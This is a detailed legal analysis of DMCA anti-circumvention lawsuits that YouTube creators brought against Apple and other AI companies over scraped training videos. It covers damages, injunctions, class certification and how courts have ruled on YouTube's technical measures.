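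ByteDance also argued that the creators were not "injured by a violation" because YouTube owns and runs the measures. If uploading a video were enough to sue, it said, every blogger on Medium and musician on Spotify could enforce those platforms' security systems. It relied on *VidAngel v. ClearPlay*, a 2023 Utah decision against a company that complained only of a competitive disadvantage. But that company had no legal interest in the copyrights or the access controls, whereas the creators own their videos. Section 1201 also makes copyright owners' authority part of the definition of circumvention, so it would be strange if they could not sue.

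Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the ByteDance case shortly before Seeborg ruled in Apple's. According to Law360, she found that the creators had plausibly alleged harm. The New York court in Reddit's case also found standing. On standing to seek an injunction, it relied on plausible injury to Reddit's copyrights in tens of thousands of posts and comments the company had written itself, according to Loeb & Loeb. Neither ruling binds Seeborg, and the creators will eventually need evidence of harm.

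### What the creators could recover

*Section 1203* of the U.S. Code lets a successful plaintiff recover either actual damages plus any of the violator's profits attributable to the violation, or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 "per act of circumvention". Statutory damages don't require the plaintiff to prove the amount of any loss. The plaintiff can choose at any time before final judgment, and so can see the evidence first.

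The creators have asked for the maximum statutory damages. Actual damages would be hard to calculate, because the creators would need evidence of what an AI company would have paid for their videos, such as a set of eight golf lessons. Apple's profits may not help much either, since the creators describe its video model as something Apple plans to commercialize.

A court can reduce the award, even to nothing, if the violator proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was breaking the law. Apple could point to the disagreement among judges about what section 1201 covers. The creators could reply that a company that keeps changing its IP addresses must know that someone is trying to keep it out.

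Statutory damages for infringement, by contrast, are counted per work, regardless of the number of copies. Under section 504 of the Copyright Act, an owner can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In a case against the internet provider Cox, a jury awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 per work, according to the *Petition Appendix* (2024) from that case. An appeals court later overturned the award.

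Most YouTubers could not get these larger sums. Section 412 generally bars statutory damages and attorney's fees unless the owner registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing it. If Matt Fisher registered an old golf lesson today, he could sue over Apple's past copying, but only for actual damages and profits. Section 1203 does not make statutory damages or attorney's fees depend on when the work was registered.

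### What counts as one act

The total depends mostly on what a court counts as one act of circumvention. Suppose a company downloads a number of videos, sending 100 requests to YouTube's servers for each, and cuts every video into 20 clips. The possible statutory damages would be:

| One act is... | 1,000 videos | 1,000,000 videos |
|---|---|---|
| **The whole scraping campaign** | $200 to $2,500 | $200 to $2,500 |
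| **Each video** | $200,000 to $2.5 million | $200 million to $2.5 billion |
| **Each clip** | $4 million to $50 million | $4 billion to $50 billion |
| **Each request** | $20 million to $250 million | $20 billion to $250 billion |

If the owners had registered all 1,000 videos in time, statutory damages for infringement would be $750,000 to $30 million, or up to $150 million if the infringement was wilful. They could recover no such damages if they had registered none of the videos.

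If the whole campaign counted as one act, the maximum statutory damages for taking a million videos would be the same as for taking one. Counting it that way also fits the technology poorly, because the creators say the software has to obtain a valid address for each video.

Counting requests would overstate the number of circumventions. Once a program has unscrambled an address, it can use it for many requests, most of which do not defeat the rolling cipher again. Counting requests might work better for the proof-of-origin tokens, which the creators say YouTube checks before sending any video data.

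The creators favour counting clips, but that works only if Apple returned to YouTube for each clip. Counting videos seems the most natural approach, but the creators say that yt-dlp can merge separate audio and video streams, so a court might have to decide whether downloading one golf lesson involved one act of circumvention or two.

#### How courts have counted

The closest precedent is the 2019 jury verdict in *VidAngel*. The jury awarded the studios $1,250 per title for circumvention on 819 titles, a little over $1 million in total, and $75,000 per title for infringement, or about $61 million. The circumvention award only weakly supports counting violations by video, because VidAngel had decrypted one disc of each title and the jury did not have to choose between counting acts and counting works.

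In *Sony v. Filipiak*, a 2005 decision from Seeborg's district, the judge awarded damages for each PlayStation circumvention device a man had sold, because the statute also lists "device" as a unit. That literal approach helps the creators argue against a single award for the whole campaign, but it does not establish how to count separate "acts".

Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) includes a "major verdict" under the DMCA that could be a sign of what is coming in AI litigation. This is most likely Post University's victory in March 2026 over Learneo, the company behind the homework site Course Hero. The jury found that Course Hero had violated section 1202, rather than section 1201, by removing the university's copyright information from course documents and substituting its own. Damages under section 1202 are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

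According to the law firm Carter Ledyard, the jury awarded the maximum of $25,000 for each of 3,015 violations, a total of $75.3 million, and Learneo plans to appeal. Bloomberg Government's *College Wins $75 Million in Course Hero Copyright Verdict* (2026) reported more than 30,000 violations, but at $25,000 each those would have totaled over $750 million. The university had projected an award of several billion dollars. Since the jury awarded the maximum for each violation, it must have counted fewer violations than the university did.

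Weld (2026) reports in *NC Judge Won't Undo $4M Philips Copyright Verdict* that a North Carolina judge upheld a $4 million DMCA award against Transtate, an independent service company, because the evidence gave the jury a "firm basis" for it.

#### The possible total against Apple

If each video counts as one act of circumvention, statutory damages for the three named plaintiffs' 508 videos would be between $101,600 and $1.27 million. If Apple downloaded all 3,098,462 videos in Panda-70M, the range would be about $620 million to $7.7 billion, or about $14 billion to $177 billion if each clip counts as a separate act.

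These larger figures are upper limits, and the actual total could be lower because the proposed class covers only creators in the United States and Apple may have used only part of the list. The Constitution also limits awards. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a case about automated phone calls, the trial court multiplied a $500 minimum by about 1.85 million calls to reach an award of $925 million. The Ninth Circuit held that a total like this can violate due process if it is severely out of proportion to the offence, and sent the case back to the trial judge.

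### Injunctions and destruction of the files

The creators first asked the court to order Apple to stop infringing their copyrights. Apple objected that they had not sued for infringement. The creators then changed the request and now want the court to impound and destroy the "audiovisual files obtained" through circumvention.

Apple's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2026) argued in a footnote that the DMCA does not allow this because it does not cover later use. Apple also cited *DISH v. Dimarco*, a 2012 Nevada decision. The court in that case impounded devices used to violate the trafficking ban, but the plaintiffs there conceded that other products were not proper targets. Apple said it would raise the issue again if the case continued.

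Ted Entertainment replied that section 1203(b)(1) allows injunctions on reasonable terms "to prevent or restrain a violation". It also cited *Apple v. Psystar*, a 2011 Ninth Circuit decision upholding an injunction Apple had won against a company that sold computers with copies of Apple's Mac software. The precedent is awkward for Apple, but Psystar had infringed Apple's copyright and violated the DMCA, so the injunction did not rest on circumvention alone.

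The creators are right that a remedy can reach beyond the conduct that makes a defendant liable, but the wording of section 1203 is a problem for them. An order to prevent a violation applies to future conduct, and deleting old files does not stop Apple from circumventing anything. The power to order destruction is in a different paragraph, which PolicyRisk's *Title 17* summarizes as covering a "device or product" involved in the violation.

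That description fits a program Apple used to get past the cipher. It fits a downloaded video less clearly, because the video was the result of the violation, not a tool for committing it. The creators could answer that the video was "involved" because obtaining it was the purpose of the violation. Neither side's brief on the July motion analyses these words.

An order against future circumvention is easier to justify, but not automatic. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must show, among other things, irreparable harm that money cannot adequately compensate. The creators would also need evidence that Apple is likely to scrape their videos again, and its researchers' use of Panda-70M in 2024 does not establish that.

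#### Could an order reach the trained model?

Even if Apple deleted the files, it would still have the model it trained on them. The creators made this problem harder to remedy by pleading that, once an AI system takes in a video, the content is "not capable of deletion or retraction". They made the same allegation against ByteDance, which cited it to argue that an injunction could not repair their injury.

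Both sides overstate how hard it is to undo training on a video. A developer usually cannot find and delete one golf lesson from a model, but it can withdraw the model or train a new one without the video. Both options are expensive, and it is unclear whether a court would order either.

To get that order, the creators would have to persuade Seeborg that the model is a product "involved in the violation", although Apple did not use it to circumvent anything and may have trained it on other data too. They would also have to show that the remedy is proportionate. The three plaintiffs own 508 of the roughly 3.1 million videos on the list, about one in 6,100. Their change to the complaint concerned files, not the model. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic likewise agreed to destroy its pirated book files but not its models.

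The Federal Trade Commission has required some companies, including the photo app company Everalbum in 2021, to delete models built on improperly obtained personal data. Those orders show that deletion is practical in some cases, but the commission was enforcing a different law.

### Certifying a class

A single creator has little reason to sue Apple alone. If damages are counted per video, Fisher's claim is worth $1,600 to $20,000, which would not cover a technical expert's fees. Section 1203 lets a court award attorney's fees to the winner, but a lawyer would first have to finance years of litigation. The small recovery and the upfront expense are a good argument for a class action.

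The creators must still satisfy Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. For a damages class, the questions that members share must outweigh those that differ between them. Members could plausibly share the questions of how YouTube's system works, whether its measures are access controls, and what Apple's software did. Several other questions could be harder to answer for the whole class at once.

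The April complaint defined the class as US creators "and/or rights-holders" whose videos Apple accessed "through circumvention". Nobody can tell who belongs to that class without first deciding whether Apple circumvented anything. If Apple won, the class would have no members for the judgment to bind. Courts call this a fail-safe class and generally reject it. The creators' first complaint against ByteDance had a better definition, tied to a named dataset. They have reserved the right to change their definition in the Apple case.

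The creators say the identifiers in the dataset make it simple to match each video to its channel. But a match identifies the uploader, who may not own the copyright. Some people upload other people's videos, and an employer or production company may own what appears on a presenter's channel. A video can also contain music or clips that belong to someone else, as the Kleins' reaction videos do.

In *Bartz*, Alsup limited the class to registered books, so the lawyers could start from an official record of who claimed each copyright. Without registration, the creators here have no comparable list of owners. The Ninth Circuit does not require plaintiffs to show at the certification stage that identifying every class member will be easy, but someone would still have to sort out competing claims before paying anyone.

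A video's presence on the list does not prove that Apple downloaded it. If Apple kept complete logs and used the same program throughout, its records could show whether it downloaded the videos of the whole class. If it changed methods, filtered the list first or bought some footage from a supplier, the answer could differ between videos. Permission could also differ, because some uploaders release their work under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse it on certain conditions.

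**Injury.** Under *TransUnion*, every class member must have standing in order to recover damages. Lost advertising revenue is a poor theory of injury for a class, since many small channels earn none. The creators therefore have a reason to rely on loss of control, the least financial of their injuries, because it would affect a hobbyist and a professional in much the same way.

If Seeborg refuses to certify a class, the three plaintiffs can continue on their own. Apple could then owe at most $1.27 million in statutory damages if he counts each video as one violation, and the plaintiffs would have much less leverage in settlement talks.

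## What the judge decided and how other courts have ruled

On 9 October 2026 Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the creators' claim. According to Sostav.ru's summary of the MediaPost report, he rejected Apple's argument based on the videos being publicly available. He said YouTube limits access to videos with its playback system, and that getting them another way may violate YouTube's technical restrictions and terms of use. The court still has to weigh the evidence and decide whether Apple broke the law.

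The sentence about YouTube's playback system comes from a Russian summary of an English news story about the legal opinion, so its exact wording is unreliable. It could be Seeborg's own view of how section 1201 applies, or his description of what the creators allege. The second is more likely, because at this stage he had to assume that their account of the technology was true.

### What the ruling means for Apple's three arguments

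The outcome means Seeborg cannot have accepted any of Apple's three arguments for all five measures, because the creators needed a plausible allegation on every element. He must have either rejected each argument or found that it depended on facts he could not yet decide.

Seeborg's reported reasoning deals most directly with the first argument, that YouTube's measures control use and not access. He seems to have agreed with the creators that letting the public watch a video through one player does not make it accessible by every other means, an unsurprising conclusion after *VidAngel*.

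Apple's second argument was that viewers do nothing in the ordinary course to get past the measures. The remark about the playback system suggests that Seeborg thought it was enough for the player to get past them. That reasoning fits the rolling cipher and the tokens, but it does not show what he thought of CAPTCHAs and IP blocking, which stop only suspicious traffic.

His view of the third argument, that Apple circumvented nothing, is the hardest to reconstruct. He must have found it plausible that Apple circumvented at least one measure. But he could have relied on the cipher alone, without deciding whether using a genuine token outside YouTube's player is circumvention.

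Sostav.ru does not mention the judge narrowing the claim. The creators pleaded only one claim, so there was little to narrow, and one plausible theory is enough for it to proceed. All five measures, including the weak ones, will therefore probably be part of discovery.

### The other rulings on YouTube

The table lists eight rulings on these measures that came before Seeborg's. The last column separates judges who thought the measures, as the plaintiffs described them, were access controls from judges who said they needed evidence to tell.

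| Case | Federal court | Date | Measures | Result | Access controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yout v. RIAA* | Connecticut | 30 September 2022 | Rolling cipher | Downloading site's suit dismissed | Yes, on the site's own account |
| *Cordova v. Huneault* | Northern California | January 2026 | Rolling cipher | Claim proceeds | Yes, as pleaded |
| Record labels v. Udio | New York | 15 April 2026 | Rolling cipher | Claim proceeds | Needs evidence |
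| Independent musicians v. Udio | New York | May 2026 | YouTube's and Spotify's controls | Claim proceeds | Yes, as pleaded |
| *UMG v. Suno* | Massachusetts | 18 August 2026 | Rolling cipher | Labels may add the claim | Needs evidence |
| *Ted Entertainment v. Snap* | Central California | 19 August 2026 | Every measure pleaded | Claim proceeds | Yes, as pleaded |
| *Justice v. Suno* | Massachusetts | 20 August 2026 | Rolling cipher | Claim proceeds | Needs evidence |
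| *Ted Entertainment v. ByteDance* | Northern California | 2 October 2026 | "At least some" of those pleaded | Claim proceeds | Yes, as pleaded |

The two groups are more alike than they look in the column, because a judge who calls the cipher an access control "as pleaded" has also left the facts for later. They differ in whether the judge found that the plaintiff's description, if true, would satisfy the statute, or found it too thin to tell.

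### *Yout*: the accused company sues first

The RIAA, the record labels' trade group, had sent notices that led Google to remove many links to the downloading site Yout from its search results. The notices also reduced Yout's advertising income. In 2020, Yout sued the RIAA for defamation and business disparagement, and sought a declaration that its software does not violate section 1201.

Underhill (2022), in *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, dismissed Yout's suit. According to Van der Sar, the court found that Yout had failed to show that it does not circumvent YouTube's measures, and Yout's other claims failed along with the one about circumvention.

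In every other case in the table, the copyright owner is the plaintiff and the judge gives its account the benefit of the doubt. In *Yout*, the plaintiff was the company accused of circumvention. Underhill had to take the company's account of the technology as true, and the company still lost, which makes *Yout* the strongest ruling in the table for the creators. But the ruling depends unusually heavily on how the company described its own software. Apple has given no such description, and it argues that the creators' description leaves a route to the files open.

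Yout appealed to the Second Circuit, with support from EFF and the software platform GitHub. It argues that YouTube's videos have no access restrictions, since anyone with a browser can watch them. RIAA, the labels' group, answers that Yout confuses the right to watch a stream with the right to download a copy. RIAA's *Appellee Brief* (2024) contends that the only plausible reading of Yout's own allegations is that the cipher effectively controls access. RIAA also has to explain why section 1201(b) does not change the result. Apple and the creators have been arguing about much the same issues.

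The appeal was still pending in April 2026, when Judge Hellerstein mentioned it in the record labels' case against Udio. Saylor's August 2026 survey of the appeals decisions includes none about YouTube.

*Yout* is the case that reached an appeals court because Yout was a plaintiff whose case had ended, so it could appeal at once. The AI companies on the list ordinarily have to wait for a final judgment.

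### *Cordova*: two YouTubers

Christopher Cordova films his encounters with public officials, and Jonathan Huneault used that footage in videos criticizing Cordova. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, which did not involve AI, Cordova sued over both the videos and the way Huneault had obtained the footage. Virginia DeMarchi, a magistrate judge in Seeborg's district, let the circumvention claim proceed even though anyone could watch Cordova's videos on YouTube.

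The case shows that the risk to people who make reaction videos is real. The Kleins, who also make reaction videos, now rely on the same theory as Cordova.

### Udio: a claim the judge could not classify

Two groups sued Udio in New York, and Hellerstein ruled in both cases. In the record labels' case, Udio argued that the rolling cipher is a copy control and that YouTube's technology works differently from the encryption on a DVD. The labels replied that one measure can control both access and copying.

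Hellerstein did not choose between them. He wrote that the complaint did not explain how the measures work in enough detail for him to classify them or to tell whether the difference from DVDs mattered. Whether they are access controls "requires a greater factual record than the pleadings contain". He held that the labels had plausibly alleged measures that "regulate access", and he invited Udio to renew its arguments once there was evidence.

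Udio could fairly object that it is odd to hold that a complaint plausibly alleges an access control when it describes the measure in too little detail for a judge to classify it. The best defence of the ruling is that the labels do not run YouTube and can hardly be expected to describe its servers in detail before discovery. But we can learn very little about the cipher from a ruling made on that basis.

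Both sides had cited *Yout*, and Hellerstein noted that the pending appeal in that case raised questions relevant to his own. He declined to predict the result and said the parties could bring him any decision later.

In May, Hellerstein ruled on a proposed class action by independent musicians. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), he found that the musicians had plausibly alleged circumvention of access controls, but dismissed their claims over derivative works and under a Tennessee consumer law. MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* reports that the circumvention claim covers Spotify's controls as well as YouTube's.

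### Suno: the fullest reasoning, and some help for Apple

*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026) is the most careful of these opinions. The labels had sued Suno only for infringement. In discovery they asked how Suno had acquired its training data, and in May 2025 it answered that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source tools including yt-dlp. The labels then asked to add a section 1201(a) claim.

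They had the defendant's own statement about where it got the files and what software it used, so they were in a much better position than the creators suing Apple, who infer both.

Saylor drew three principles from earlier cases:

1. An access control does not have to keep everybody out. The statute defines one by the authorized process it requires, which presupposes that some people will complete the process and get in.
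2. A measure does not control access if people can readily reach the work without meeting it.
3. Using the authorized process is not circumvention, even for someone who has no permission to use it.

Saylor used the first principle to reject Suno's main argument, that YouTube's recordings are free for anyone to stream. He wrote that "what matters is the process used to stream the videos". He added that, by Suno's reasoning, the encryption on a DVD would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a licensed player with every disc.

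Saylor relied on *Lexmark*, *MDY* and a 2020 Fifth Circuit decision, *Digital Data Systems v. Petrolink*, for the second principle. Digital Data's software collected data from oil and gas drilling and stored it in a database. The software's query interface worked only when a USB dongle was plugged into the laptop. Petrolink accessed the database directly, through the open-source program that the software used to store it. The Fifth Circuit held that the dongle did not effectively control access, because other programs could open the database without it.

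*Petrolink* is a good precedent for Apple if YouTube's servers send files to anyone who has the right address. Saylor had no reason to apply it to Suno, because nobody had suggested a ready way to reach the recordings except through YouTube's player. Apple does suggest one, arguing that the creators' complaint leaves the file addresses open, so Saylor did not reject this argument.

The third principle favors Apple even more. Saylor followed *I.M.S.*, the New York case about a borrowed password, and reconciled it with *VidAngel* on the ground that only authorized players had been given the keys to the discs. He then said that he could not yet tell whether the downloading tools circumvent. They would if they bypassed the cipher altogether, but not if they used an issued key to decode it, and they might do something in between.

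That leaves any company that used yt-dlp significant room to argue that running YouTube's own player code amounts to using an issued key. A court could accept that the cipher is an access control and still find that yt-dlp does not circumvent it.

The labels alleged that YouTube encrypts the address of each media file, but they did not say how the player handles the encrypted address. Saylor thought it reasonable to infer that the player must decrypt or descramble the address to find the file. The creators suing Apple allege this step expressly, so the judge in their case does not have to infer it.

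Two days later Saylor ruled in a proposed class action against Suno by the country artist Tony Justice. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) says that the court adopted the reasoning of the labels' case. Saylor dismissed only one of the three counts Suno challenged. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno* reports that this count was brought under the Tennessee consumer statute, which the plaintiffs told the court they had cited by mistake.

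### Snap, ByteDance and Runway

The creators won the first ruling in their own series of cases, in the suit against Snap. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports that Judge Birotte allowed their claim to go forward. His ruling was the most favourable to them of the 2026 rulings because he accepted every technological measure they had pleaded.

Snap's researchers made Panda-70M by dividing millions of videos into clips, which presumably required the footage, whereas Apple only used the finished list. The ruling against Snap therefore helps the creators with the legal status of YouTube's measures, but not with proving that Apple downloaded anything.

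Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley also found the claim against ByteDance plausible. The complaint that survived was the amended one, which described the measures more fully. According to Law360, she found that ByteDance plausibly circumvented "at least some" of them, so she may think that others do not qualify. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) identifies MagicVideo, which generates video from text and images, as one of the models at issue.

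Seeborg and Corley sit in the same district and ruled a week apart, though neither had to follow the other.

Around the start of November, a New York judge refused to dismiss a proposed class action against the video company Runway over scraped YouTube videos, finding the allegations sufficient at this point, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. This is not one of Ted Entertainment's cases. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) lists two suits against Runway before Judge Kaplan, led by Ace Cam and Businessing. The ruling may have come from Lewis Kaplan, who decided the first DVD case in 2000. The Second Circuit upheld that decision in *Corley*.

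### How uniform are the courts?

The creators told Seeborg in August that courts had consistently rejected Apple's arguments, and counted eight that had. The results strongly support them. Courts have ruled on section 1201 claims over YouTube downloads ten times, including Seeborg's own ruling and the one against Runway, and the company or person accused of circumvention lost every time.

The ten rulings come from only eight judges, because Hellerstein and Saylor each issued two. When the creators filed their brief on 24 August, seven of the rulings had been issued, by five judges. If those seven are among the eight "courts" in the brief, the eight include at most six different judges.

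Several judges have also assessed the same few descriptions of YouTube, all written by lawyers for copyright owners. The labels' complaints against Udio and Suno both describe the cipher in paragraph 53 and the tools for defeating it in paragraph 54, and the judges summarize those paragraphs in very similar terms. The creators are bringing much the same claim against one company after another.

The judges have relied on one another's rulings less than one might expect. *Justice* plainly follows *UMG v. Suno*, but the same judge decided both. Hellerstein declined to rely on *Yout*. Most of the rulings draw on the DVD cases, which are binding on many of these judges. Trial courts in California must follow *VidAngel*, and those in New York and Connecticut must follow the Second Circuit's decision in *Corley*.

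Saylor had no binding precedent to follow. As he noted, neither the Supreme Court nor the First Circuit, which hears appeals from Massachusetts, has interpreted the provision. He found the DVD cases persuasive. That is better evidence that the creators' legal position is sound than another California ruling would be, though his third principle qualifies it.

The judges on the list agree on one legal point: none has accepted that a claim over YouTube's measures fails just because the public can watch the videos for free. Apple relied heavily on that argument, which now looks unlikely to succeed before another trial judge.

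There is almost no agreement about the technology because no court has tested the parties' accounts of it. No judge has heard an engineer explain what YouTube's servers do with an unsigned request. In nine of the ten rulings, the court assumed the copyright owner's account was true, and in *Yout* it assumed Yout's was. The ruling in Suno's case was on a request to amend a complaint instead of a motion to dismiss, but Saylor applied the same standard.

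The creators' brief also treats a refusal to dismiss as a rejection of the defendant's arguments, which is not always right. Hellerstein told Udio to raise its arguments again, and Saylor accepted a version of Apple's rule about valid credentials. Some judges have endorsed the creators' theory on the pleadings, while others have found it only plausible enough to investigate.

Claims over measures other than YouTube's have had mixed results. Reddit's claim over Google's SearchGuard survived, but Google's own claim over it did not. Judge Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim over robots.txt.

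### The suits against OpenAI, Amazon and Nvidia

Three of the creators' other cases are pending in courts in the Ninth Circuit. When Sostav.ru listed related disputes in October, it mentioned claims against all three companies being sued but reported no rulings on those claims.

The creators sued Nvidia in November 2025, before they sued Apple. Nvidia asked Judge Edward Davila in San Jose to hear its motion to dismiss on 28 May 2026 (*Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Nvidia's argument about copy controls overlaps heavily with Apple's.

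The case against Amazon is before Judge Whitehead in Seattle and concerns Nova Reel, Amazon's video model. Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports that Amazon called the allegations "entirely speculative" because the creators had not linked the company to particular datasets. Apple lacks this argument because its researchers named Panda-70M in their own study. Amazon could therefore win even if Whitehead agreed with every ruling on YouTube's measures, and such a win would have little bearing on Apple's case. By the end of July, Amazon and Apple were both seeking dismissal, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

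**OpenAI.** The creators filed Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) on 24 August, the same day as their brief against Apple. Judge Beth Labson Freeman, who sits in San Jose in the same district as Seeborg, is due to hear the motion on 17 December 2026. She can consider that district's Apple, ByteDance and *Cordova* rulings, but she does not have to follow them.
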